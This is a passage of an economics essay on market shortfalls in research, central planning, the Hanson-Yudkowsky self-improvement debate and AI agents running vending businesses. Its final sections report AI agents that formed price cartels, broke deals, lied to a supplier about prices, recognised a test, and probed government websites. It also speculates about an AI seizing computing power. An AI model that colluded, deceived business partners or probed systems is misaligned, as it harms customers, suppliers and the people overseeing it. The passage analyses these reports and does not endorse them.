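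Legal liability would give developers enough reason to prevent ordinary accidents but not the worst disasters, although some argue that they already have enough reason to be careful. If courts made them pay for the harm they cause, developers would take the public's losses into account, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would use up the entire value of a $1 trillion developer, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent an even worse one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that developers would pay for the risk while they still can. Courts would then have to judge how bad an accident might have been.

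Reputation also restrains developers. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after some of its agents probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have found the pause hard to justify. The pause followed an incident that customers and officials could see, however, and reputation gives much less protection against a danger that produces no warning.

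Regulation can change the pace for every developer at once, as civil rights law did for employers. But it applies only within a country's borders, and officials may know less about the technology than the companies do. Officials would need less knowledge to require incident reports and outside tests than to limit how fast anyone may train a model, but those requirements would also do less to curb the race among developers.

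The most basic objection to all these proposals is that slowing down might not reduce the risk. Less careful developers could take the lead. Chips could pile up during a pause and make progress faster once it ended, and some safety problems may be impossible to study until more capable models exist. A delay also postpones any benefits from AI. If those benefits are worth $3.2 trillion a year, as in the earlier example, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile on Jones's values. A delay might not achieve even that small reduction if nobody learned how to make AI safer during the year.

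## Comparing markets with central planners

AI developers probably do too little safety research, and companies in general do too little research of any kind. Demsetz argued that such shortfalls count against markets only if another system would do better. The most complete alternative is central planning, in which one authority owns the land and factories and decides what each produces. A planner would have no rivals to race, and every spillover would fall within its own economy, so in theory it would have no reason to neglect the future. Economists began arguing in 1920 about whether such a system could work, and AI has reopened the argument.

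### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owned all the means of production but let people trade consumer goods. If people swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners could see how much they valued each. But the state would own all the steel, machines and land, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices.

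Mises gave the example of a new railway. Suppose it would use 200,000 tonnes of steel and five million days of labour, and would save 300,000 tonnes of coal a year (these figures are invented). Without prices, planners couldn't compare the steel and labour with the coal saved, so they couldn't tell whether the line was worth building. In a market, the price of steel shows roughly what other buyers would pay for it. If a railway covers its costs, its customers value it more than whatever the same steel and labour would have produced elsewhere. Mises accepted that planners could manage without prices if nothing ever changed, because they could keep copying what the market had done before.

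Enrico Barone showed in 1908 that the right prices for a socialist economy were the solution to a very large set of equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that nobody needed to solve them. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every input and tell the managers of state-owned plants to use the cheapest methods and to expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The Board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, points out that a profit-seeking firm under perfect competition would produce the same amount as a manager following these instructions.

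Suppose the Board sets the price of steel at $500 a tonne. Factories ask for 12 million tonnes but the mills offer only 10 million, so the Board raises the price. At $600 the mills offer 12 million and the factories want 11 million, so the Board lowers it, and the price eventually settles at about $567. The Board never has to know how anyone makes or uses steel. It would also decide how much the whole economy invested. Jacek Kochanowicz, introducing a 1990 edition of Mises, writes that Lange considered this a major advantage of socialism, because investment would no longer swing with short-lived opinions about future profits.

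Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no single mind has the facts such a plan requires. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. These facts change before anyone can compile them, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in quality or location. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of these firms know, or need to know, why tin has become scarce.

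Lange's Board would face this difficulty as soon as it set a price for "steel", because mills make thousands of grades and deliver them to different places on different dates. In 1940 Hayek conceded that trial and error might work if conditions hardly changed. He later went further, arguing that some economic knowledge does not exist until people compete and trade. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) makes the strongest version of this claim, that without private ownership and the freedom to start businesses, nobody can create the information that coordinates an economy. It also quotes the economist Fritz Machlup, who judged that Mises had won because writers on planning no longer doubted that planners needed prices. But Lange's scheme used prices too, so Machlup's verdict doesn't settle whether a board could find good ones.

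### Computing, knowledge and incentives

Faster computers would help with only part of a planner's job. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange wrote that if he were answering Hayek and Robbins again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market a slow, pre-electronic computing device that tends to overshoot, though he admitted that some problems would be too large for any computer. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises that is hostile to planning, Yuri Maltsev repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that, even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete and consistent plan for the following year. The fastest computers are now about a billion times as fast as those of the mid-1980s, which would cut 30,000 years to about a quarter of an hour, so computing is probably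 no longer the main obstacle.

A computer still needs figures to work on. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for example, covers how to compute a plan but not how the planners arrive at their targets. Goldstein and Salib distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it. Computers clearly help to aggregate facts that people have already recorded. But much of what workers and customers know is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot readily communicate it. They reveal it when they choose among real products at real prices.

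People may also have reason to hide what they know. Suppose a state-owned plant can make 120 tractors a month, and its manager earns a bonus for meeting the plan. If he admits to 120, the planners will demand 120, and he will miss the target whenever a machine breaks. If he reports 100, he collects his bonus nearly every month. Even with a perfect computer, the planners would then be working from a false number. A private owner who can sell every tractor at a profit earns less by making 100 than by making 120. Markets don't remove the problem entirely. Terry found that managers of listed companies also cut worthwhile research to meet a profit forecast. But a company that wastes too much can lose its customers to rivals.

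### The Soviet record

Soviet planners mostly set quantities, telling each plant what to make and where to send it, and they often left prices unchanged for years while shops ran out of goods. They never tried Lange's scheme, so the Soviet record is evidence about only one kind of planning. That record is also hard to measure, because prices that planners fix are a poor guide to what goods are worth.

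Planners can make an economy invest. Soviet investment rose from about 15 per cent of output in 1950 to about 30 per cent by the early 1980s. Western estimates put Soviet research at around 3.5 per cent of output in the 1980s, a larger share than in the United States. Growth was fast at first, averaging 5.8 per cent a year from 1928 to 1940 and 5.7 per cent in the 1950s, according to Gur Ofer's 1987 survey, *Soviet Economic Growth*. These averages leave out the human suffering, including a famine in the early 1930s that followed the forced collectivisation of farms and killed more than five million people.

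Growth then slowed to 5.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, 3.7 per cent in the early 1970s and 2 per cent in the early 1980s. In the 1950s, when the country invested about a fifth of its output, each extra rouble of yearly output took about 3.5 roubles of investment. By the early 1980s it took about 15. Part of that investment only replaced worn-out equipment, but even allowing for this, returns fell very sharply.

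Economists disagree about why the Soviet economy declined. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and schooling. They blamed the difficulty of replacing workers with machines. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.4. If capital initially earns half of output and a country quadruples its machines per worker, the extra output from one more machine falls by half when the elasticity is 1, but by more than 90 per cent when it is 0.4. Japan and South Korea also grew by accumulating capital, but their returns fell less sharply, so planning may have made substitution harder.

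Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), put more weight on particular decisions. The Soviet Union had run out of underemployed farm workers to move into industry. Planners then spent heavily on re-equipping old factories and on oil and mineral projects in Siberia, while the military took many of the best researchers. If Allen is right, wiser planners could have avoided much of the slowdown in Soviet growth.

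Weak incentives would have been harder to correct. Joseph Berliner's *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) explains why plant managers avoided new methods. A manager who stopped a production line to install a better process might miss the year's target and lose his bonus, and if the process worked, the planners would raise his next target. Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, which saves energy by forming molten steel directly into slabs, and planners could order mills to use it. Yet by the late 1980s Soviet mills cast less than a fifth of their steel this way, while Japanese mills cast more than nine-tenths.

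The Hungarian economist János Kornai listed about a hundred major innovations since 1917 and found that only one, synthetic rubber, first came from a socialist country. He chose the list himself, and it covers civilian products, while the Soviet Union had many of its best engineers working on weapons and spacecraft. Still, one is very few given how much the Soviet Union spent on research. The high returns that Jones and Summers calculated come from an economy where companies compete to use discoveries, so a planner who spent more on research might get much less for each dollar.

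### Planning inside firms

Market economies also contain a great deal of central planning, within firms. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly, since people have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. An employer saves some of these costs by telling employees what to do. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so it should expand only until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

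Suppose a carmaker can buy a set of brakes for $100, plus $8 for negotiating with the supplier and checking the work. If it can make them for $104, including the managers' time, it should do so. If the company is already so large that stretched managers raise the cost of making them to $112, it should buy them.

Computers have helped some firms plan on a large scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how the biscuit chain Mrs Fields began using a system at headquarters in the 1980s to send each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart, which now employs about two million people, began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock.

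Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that such firms can plan only because markets surround them. He relies on Murray Rothbard, who held that a firm can't tell whether one of its departments makes a profit unless an outside market sets a price for what that department produces. A single firm that owned everything would have no such prices. Mises had made the same point about the internal accounts of large companies.

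Davidson's historical example is less convincing. During a downturn in 1924, General Motors discovered that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, had dealers send in reports and hired an outside company to supply figures on new registrations. General Motors did need outside facts, but a state planner could count car registrations too. More importantly, a firm that plans badly loses customers and may have to close, while a state planner can keep a failing plant open for decades at everyone else's expense.

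### Penicillin

Central direction has sometimes worked very well for research. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but for more than a decade nobody turned it into a usable drug. A team at Oxford showed in 1940 that it cured infected mice, then struggled to make enough to treat a single patient. In 1941 the team's leader, Howard Florey, went to the United States to seek help producing it.

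A government laboratory in Illinois found that the penicillin mould produced far more of the drug when it grew in a by-product of cornstarch production, and later found a better strain on a mouldy melon. Federal agencies coordinated about 20 companies and let them share results without fear of antitrust action. Without this coordination, the companies would have had good reason to keep their methods secret from one another. American production rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

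The officials' planning problem was unusually easy because they had one goal, could measure progress in units of the drug, and hardly had to worry about cost during a war. They also relied mainly on scientific knowledge. Hayek had accepted that well-chosen experts might be the best people to command that kind of knowledge, but he added that somebody still has to choose them. In 1948 the Soviet authorities chose badly, banning the teaching of genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theory of inheritance. Biologists there could not openly return to genetics until the mid-1960s. A mistake like this does less damage when many separate funders pay for research.

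### AI at headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes central control more attractive, because it can write down local knowledge and keep track of far more of it than people can. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. Each manager makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards, she and headquarters bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if the bargaining fails, so she expects a better deal and has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes each manager's effort more productive.

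In this model, *λ* (lambda) is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. *α* (alpha) is the share of her productivity that she would keep if she worked without headquarters. For each extra dollar that her effort yields when she works with headquarters on one café, central ownership adds (*λ* − 1)/6 to her reward and takes away *α*/2. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore better whenever

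*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If *α* is 0.2, for example, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

The result changes when the manager's knowledge is tacit. If only she knows what her customers want and she can't pass it on, headquarters gains nothing by owning her ovens, because it can't use them without her. She also has less reason to learn about her customers if she doesn't own the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. But if an AI can learn the customers' tastes from sales records, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and the earlier condition applies again.

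Headquarters may also be unable to follow every café at once. If there are *N* cafés and it can follow only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

With 21 cafés and *α* at 0.5, a headquarters that can follow only 7 of them needs *λ* above 4.65, while one with an AI that can follow all 21 needs *λ* above only 1.55.

As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Other changes may have contributed to this rise, and the largest retailers still compete with one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may handle rare situations badly, that even machines can't foresee every event a contract would need to cover, and that the law may require humans to make some decisions.

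AI could also lead to decentralization. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, points out that much tacit knowledge is at headquarters. The head office of a restaurant chain knows about marketing and supply chains, while the local owner often follows a manual. With a capable AI, that owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, so small firms would have it too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from headquarters, but they expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this where businesses depend heavily on one another.

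Goldfarb also doubts that such a model can support broad conclusions about command economies. He is right, because the model has no rival firms, customers or market prices. It gives a reason to expect larger firms, but a planner for the whole economy would still have to find prices for steel and land.

Davidson argues that AI can't do this, because some knowledge exists only when people choose. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. Few people could say offhand what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They might refuse to pay $1.99 at an airport with a free fountain nearby, but gladly pay $1.49 after walking five miles on a hot day.

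A shop doesn't need to know this in advance. It can forecast sales from the weather and past purchases, then adjust its orders when the forecast is wrong. A planner could do the same if it let people choose what to buy, as Mises's state and Lange's Board both would. Davidson's argument is stronger for new products, because customers can't choose something that nobody has made. In a market, a person with an odd idea needs to persuade only one backer. A planner could run experiments too, but only those it thought of or approved. It could give independent teams their own budgets and let them compete, but that would recreate part of a market.

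Lange thought planners had the advantage in long-term investment. He argued that today's prices reflect today's conditions, and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, the television industry created the demand for television sets. He wanted planners to calculate future shadow prices, which measure how much more a plan would achieve with one more unit of each good. Arrow also saw that most goods to be delivered decades from now have no market price. But a shadow price for steel in 20 years is only as accurate as the forecasts used to calculate it. An AI might forecast better than Soviet planners did, but if companies can use the same AI, their investment decisions will improve too.

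### A planner that knows everything

Goldstein and Salib argue that even a superintelligent planner might not beat the market. They imagine a planner that wants to maximise everyone's welfare, in a future where people have solved the problem of combining information and have nothing left to invent. The welfare theorems imply that a market without failures would already reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, and that a government could redistribute income as it wished. At best, the planner might reach the same result at a lower cost.

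The logic is sound, but the assumptions rule out the shortfalls most relevant to this question. One assumption is that people have nothing left to invent, so an economy can't do too little research. The theorems also require a price for everything that affects anyone, and research spillovers have no price. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that, without a policy to correct this, almost all the benefits of science go to people who did not pay for it.

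Suppose a discovery costs $60 million and ten million people could use it. Half of them value it at $20 and half at $8, so it is worth $140 million in total. A firm that held the patent and had to charge everyone the same price would choose $20, which brings in $100 million and excludes half the users. A planner that paid for the research and gave away the result would create $40 million more value. If the discovery cost $110 million, no firm could recover the cost at a single price, although it would still be worth making.

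Goldstein and Salib expect such failures to shrink as AI makes agreements cheaper to reach, letting everyone who benefits from something bargain over how to pay for it. They add that a larger population lowers the cost per person. The $60 million discovery would cost ten million people $6 each, and a billion people only 6 cents. But even with cheaper contracts, each person would still gain by letting the others pay. Anyone who values the discovery at $20 has a reason to claim it is worth less to them. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even one buyer and one seller can't always reach an efficient deal without outside money if neither knows what the good is worth to the other. If AI could reveal everyone's true valuation, bargaining would be easier, but a planner with the same information could fund the discovery without negotiating with ten million people.

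Hayek's argument also favors markets less here than in ordinary trade. People who buy tin reveal how much they want it, but someone who avoids an illness because a stranger took a vaccine makes no choice that reveals what the protection was worth. Mises noticed that the accounts of a waterworks would similarly leave out the beauty of a waterfall it might spoil. A government has to estimate such values when it decides what to fund, and so would an AI planner.

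A planner therefore does worst with ordinary goods, where prices work well, and best with research that has large spillovers. This is a much stronger argument for more public funding of research within a market economy, which Goldstein and Salib also accept, than for a planned economy. In the American penicillin programme, for example, officials coordinated the research while private companies made most of the drug.

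## Working out which shortfalls an AI could avoid

A central planner would collect every spillover from its research, but it would also have to run the rest of the economy. A single AI might collect many of the same benefits in another way, by improving itself until it outgrew the economy around it. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which they had argued about this possibility in 2008. ("Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement.)

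### A company that improves its own tools

People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. Engineers design chips with software, for example, and better chips run better design software. Hanson began with a thought experiment about a company, UberTool, that finds an unusually promising circle of this kind and spends millions on it. The company sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, and uses each one to make the next. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

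The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and the kind of linked text that the web later used. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on the right tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team much more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

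Hanson therefore expected improvements to spread through trade and copying. Firms buy from one another, so a successful firm enriches its suppliers. Competitors copy what they can see, and shared technical standards let them copy more. He thought farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life had, mainly because information leaked more easily. UberTool would have to develop for itself all the small improvements that its rivals got from each other.

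Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors but added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse might save a programmer an hour a week, but it leaves the programmer's brain unchanged. An AI that discovered a better way of reasoning could rewrite itself to use it, and the improved version would look for the next discovery. The AI would benefit without selling or publishing anything, so rivals would have less to copy. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain a bigger advantage than human teams with tools.

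One team that lost its funding is weak evidence either way. The record of AI companies so far supports Hanson on copying, since open-weight models have trailed the best models by only months. But those companies sell access to their models and their staff change jobs, so their ideas can leak in more ways than those of an AI that did its own research in private.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky later tried to turn his side of the argument into an economic question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what return an AI would get from "cognitive reinvestment", meaning using its thinking to get more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms so that it could think better.

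The return, *k*, is the further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, an initial gain of 100 leads to another 50, then 25, and the total approaches 200. For any *k* below 1, the total approaches 100 / (1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.9 gives 1,000. If *k* is above 1, each round brings a larger gain than the last until something reduces *k* to 1 or less.

The speed of each round matters as much as *k*. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where *k* was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI can perhaps rewrite part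 of its software in a day, but building a new chip factory takes years.

Yudkowsky described the outcomes for three ranges of *k*. If *k* is below 1, perhaps because each tenfold increase in computing power yields only one more step of the same size, even a large supply of copied geniuses achieves little. A *k* slightly above 1 fits the steady growth of the world economy. AI would then speed growth up gradually, and no single system would matter much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the first AI to reach that level could buy or steal more computing power and get far ahead of everyone else.

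He considered the last case plausible because people have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in bigger brains or faster neurons. If he is right, economic history understates what an AI could do. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would grow at the economy's pace, but we can't infer *k* from it. And *k* probably wouldn't stay constant. In the Jones model, for instance, most industries get smaller returns as their ideas accumulate. Yudkowsky presented the value of *k* as an open question that somebody ought to study.

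### Three questions

Even an AI with a modest *k* could outdo the economy by avoiding its mistakes. But it has an advantage in a particular case only if the economy really leaves worthwhile work undone, the cause doesn't apply to the AI, and the AI could act on the opportunity.

The evidence above shows a large shortfall in research and a smaller, less certain one in infrastructure. What causes them needs closer examination, because greater intelligence would remove only some of those causes.

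Greater intelligence would not help an AI avoid shortfalls caused by a missing incentive. If rivals and customers would get most of the benefit of a discovery, a firm with perfect foresight would decline to look for it, and would be surer of that decision than a human board. An AI could more easily avoid shortfalls caused by missing knowledge. The weaving firms near Mumbai had not heard of practices that any AI trained on management textbooks would know, though the AI would still need somebody to give it local information, such as which loom jams in damp weather.

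An AI could also relieve people who have more to think about than they can manage, such as mill owners who spend every day on breakdowns or scientists who have to rank thousands of grant proposals. But it couldn't identify the best proposals if neither their contents nor anything else it knew predicted which would succeed.

Whether an AI could avoid conflicts of interest depends on its goals. The football cutters in Sialkot and the managers of Soviet plants misled the people above them to protect their own pay. Copies of one AI that all wanted the same thing would have no reason to deceive each other, but copies working for different owners might.

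Often the obstacle is permission or time. An AI certain in 2012 that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money would have had no more power over the Bank than Yudkowsky had. An AI could design a power line across Texas in an afternoon but would still wait years for land and permits. A trial of a drug for early-stage cancer would also take years.

The table applies these questions to three arrangements. A unified AI is one system, or many copies with a single goal, that controls large resources and does its own research. An AI-run firm has AI managers but buys, sells and competes under the same laws as other firms. Competing AIs have different owners or goals.

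| Shortfall | One unified AI | An AI-run firm in a market | Many competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Avoids it for discoveries it can use itself, but not for those that only help others, unless it cares about them | Mostly shares it, since rivals still copy the results | Share it, and faster copying could make it worse |
| Long horizons | Avoids it if its goals are long-term and it expects to keep control | Depends on its owners and on what investors can see | Depends on their goals, and a race would favour quick payoffs |
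| Infrastructure | Can plan its own network, but still needs land, permits and materials | Mostly shares it | Might bargain more cheaply, but each would still prefer that others paid |
| Organisational practice | Avoids most of it, by giving every copy the better method | Avoids much of it within the firm | Each improves its own practice, but may keep the best methods secret |

Organisational practice is the only row in which an ordinary AI-run firm has a clear advantage. An AI manager does not leave and take good practices with it, as managers of the Indian mills did, and a firm could install a better version in every plant on the same day. The firm would keep most of the extra profit, so it would have good reason to do this.

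A unified AI has the most to gain, but it would have no rival laboratory to correct a mistake like the Soviet ban on genetics.

### Keeping a larger share

Suppose a research project costs 100 and produces benefits of 400. A firm that can keep 20 per cent of the benefits would receive 80, so it declines and society misses a net gain of 300. An actor that can keep 30 per cent would receive 120, so it funds the project. The project is profitable only for an actor that can keep more than 25 per cent. The two actors are equally clever and patient, and both know exactly what the research would produce.

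An AI might keep a larger share of the benefits from its discoveries because it has more uses for them. If one system runs factories, hospitals and laboratories, it collects benefits that would otherwise go to three companies. Nelson saw the same advantage in human firms with many lines of business.

Secrecy would also raise the AI's share, but it could shrink the total. If the AI hides its discovery and the benefits fall from 400 to 200, it must keep 60 per cent of them to receive the same 120. With that share it still funds the project, and society gains 100 instead of nothing. But if a university would soon have made the same discovery and published it, secrecy leaves everyone except the AI worse off. An AI that grows by keeping its gains, as Yudkowsky imagined, therefore does not necessarily make the economy more efficient.

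Cheaper research would change the firm's decision without changing anyone's share. If AI researchers could do the same project for 50, the firm that keeps 20 per cent would make a profit of 30 and go ahead. A firm that kept only 10 per cent would still decline.

### Better choices or more researchers

Choosing projects better raises productivity only until all the worthwhile projects have funding. Suppose an AI closed the whole gap by quadrupling research effort, the top of the range that Jones and Williams estimated. With the exponents used earlier for the American economy (*λ* of 0.75 and *β* of 3), productivity would eventually be about 41 per cent higher than otherwise. That would be worth trillions of dollars a year, but growth would return to its old rate after the adjustment.

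Copying AI researchers could have a larger effect because their number can keep rising. A human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while a company can start another copy of a trained AI as soon as it has the computing power. With the same exponents, each doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by about 19 per cent. If effort doubled every year, productivity growth would approach 19 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent when effort rises by 4 per cent a year.

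Ten such doublings would take a thousand times as much AI labour, and so a vast amount of hardware and electricity unless the models became much more efficient. Adding AI researchers also doesn't speed up every kind of work. If a project needs ten months of thinking and ten months of laboratory tests, a million AI researchers can cut it from twenty months to ten but no further, unless they find a way to do fewer tests. So the number of researchers could matter far more than their choice of projects, but only in fields where thinking is the scarce input.

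This also means an AI could overtake the human economy even if markets were perfectly efficient. An AI whose copies cost more than human scientists might fail to catch up even if markets wasted half of all research effort.

### Would AIs look further ahead?

Goldstein and Salib argue that agents who live much longer than people will invest further ahead. Someone who expects to be alive in a thousand years has a selfish reason to care what the world will be like then. Goldstein and Salib accept that such agents would prefer private investments, from which they keep the whole gain, but think they might also fund some technology that everyone can use, because they would live to enjoy the faster growth.

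A long life matters only when the owner can't sell the investment, as with a scientific discovery that everybody uses for free. A 70-year-old can plant a forest that will be ready in 40 years and sell it in ten, at a price that reflects the future timber.

Even then, living longer may have only a small effect, and owning a large share of whatever benefits helps more. Suppose a discovery costs $1 billion and makes the world $1 billion a year richer. A selfish agent that owns a thousandth of the world economy would gain $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, this is worth about $31 million to an agent with 50 years to live and about $50 million to one with 1,000 years, so neither would pay for the discovery alone. The agent with 1,000 years would break even only if it did not discount the future at all. An agent that owned a tenth of the economy would pay for the discovery even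 if it had only 50 years to live.

AIs may also have short lives. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had published results for Claude Opus 5 by early August 2026 and for its successor, Opus 5.5, by late September. An AI that expected its developer to replace it would have little selfish reason to plan ten years ahead, though it might still do so if its successor would have the same goals. The risk of losing control of its assets works like a discount rate. If that risk is 10 per cent a year, $100 due in 20 years is worth only about $12 to the AI, even if it is perfectly patient.

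How far ahead an AI plans also depends on the goals its developer trains or instructs it to pursue. A company could build an AI with no fear of death and still tell it to maximise this quarter's profit. If several companies did so, their AIs would have conflicting goals and the same reasons as human managers to take customers from each other.

### AI agents running a business

Several recent tests have examined whether AI agents can act on opportunities over months instead of minutes. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, where they had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Two of the models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant. These failures did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory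 filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the cause.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the test more realistic. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet and negotiates by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A model is eliminated if it fails to pay the vending machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over six runs. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428. Astra cost $810 to run and Sol cost $104. After subtracting those costs and the starting money, the two made almost the same profit, about $14,200 for Astra and $13,800 for Sol.

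That is much better than in 2025, when models often lost track of what they were doing, but it may still be far below what a person could achieve. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's average. That figure does not come from people taking the test.

Some models also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A low score may therefore be partly due to suspicion, not poor business sense.

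None of this measures long-term investment, because only the bank balance after one year counts. A model that stopped buying stock near the end of the year would be following its instructions, however good the next year's prospects were.

In another version of the test, several AIs run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In a later game reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. This behaviour can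 therefore change greatly from one model to the next.

Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Like business stealing, a lie like this moves money from the supplier to the AI without increasing the total. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly warns that a simulation does not prove that a model would act the same way in a real company. Still, these games don't support the hope that competing AIs will cooperate for everyone's benefit just because they are capable. The models were told to maximise their own balances, and they mostly did so at the expense of customers, suppliers or each other.

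### Real shops

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to refill the machines. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic's office was doing so well he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and most customers there work for an AI company.

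In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded the AI running a kiosk in their office to give away its stock. It also ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and its $1,000 was soon gone. A human shopkeeper would probably have noticed that the customers were joking. In a real market, some people would exploit such a weakness for money.

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. By September the money was down to $60,000 and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the rest would last less than eight months, though some of the early spending presumably went on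 opening the shop. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

Luna also had trouble keeping to its own rules. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory, and Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. A good practice lapsed even though the manager who introduced it was still there. This was one shop run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among the strongest models, so it can't show what the best AI would do. The lapse still matters because organisational practice was supposed to be an AI-run firm's clearest advantage.

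### Trading and forecasting

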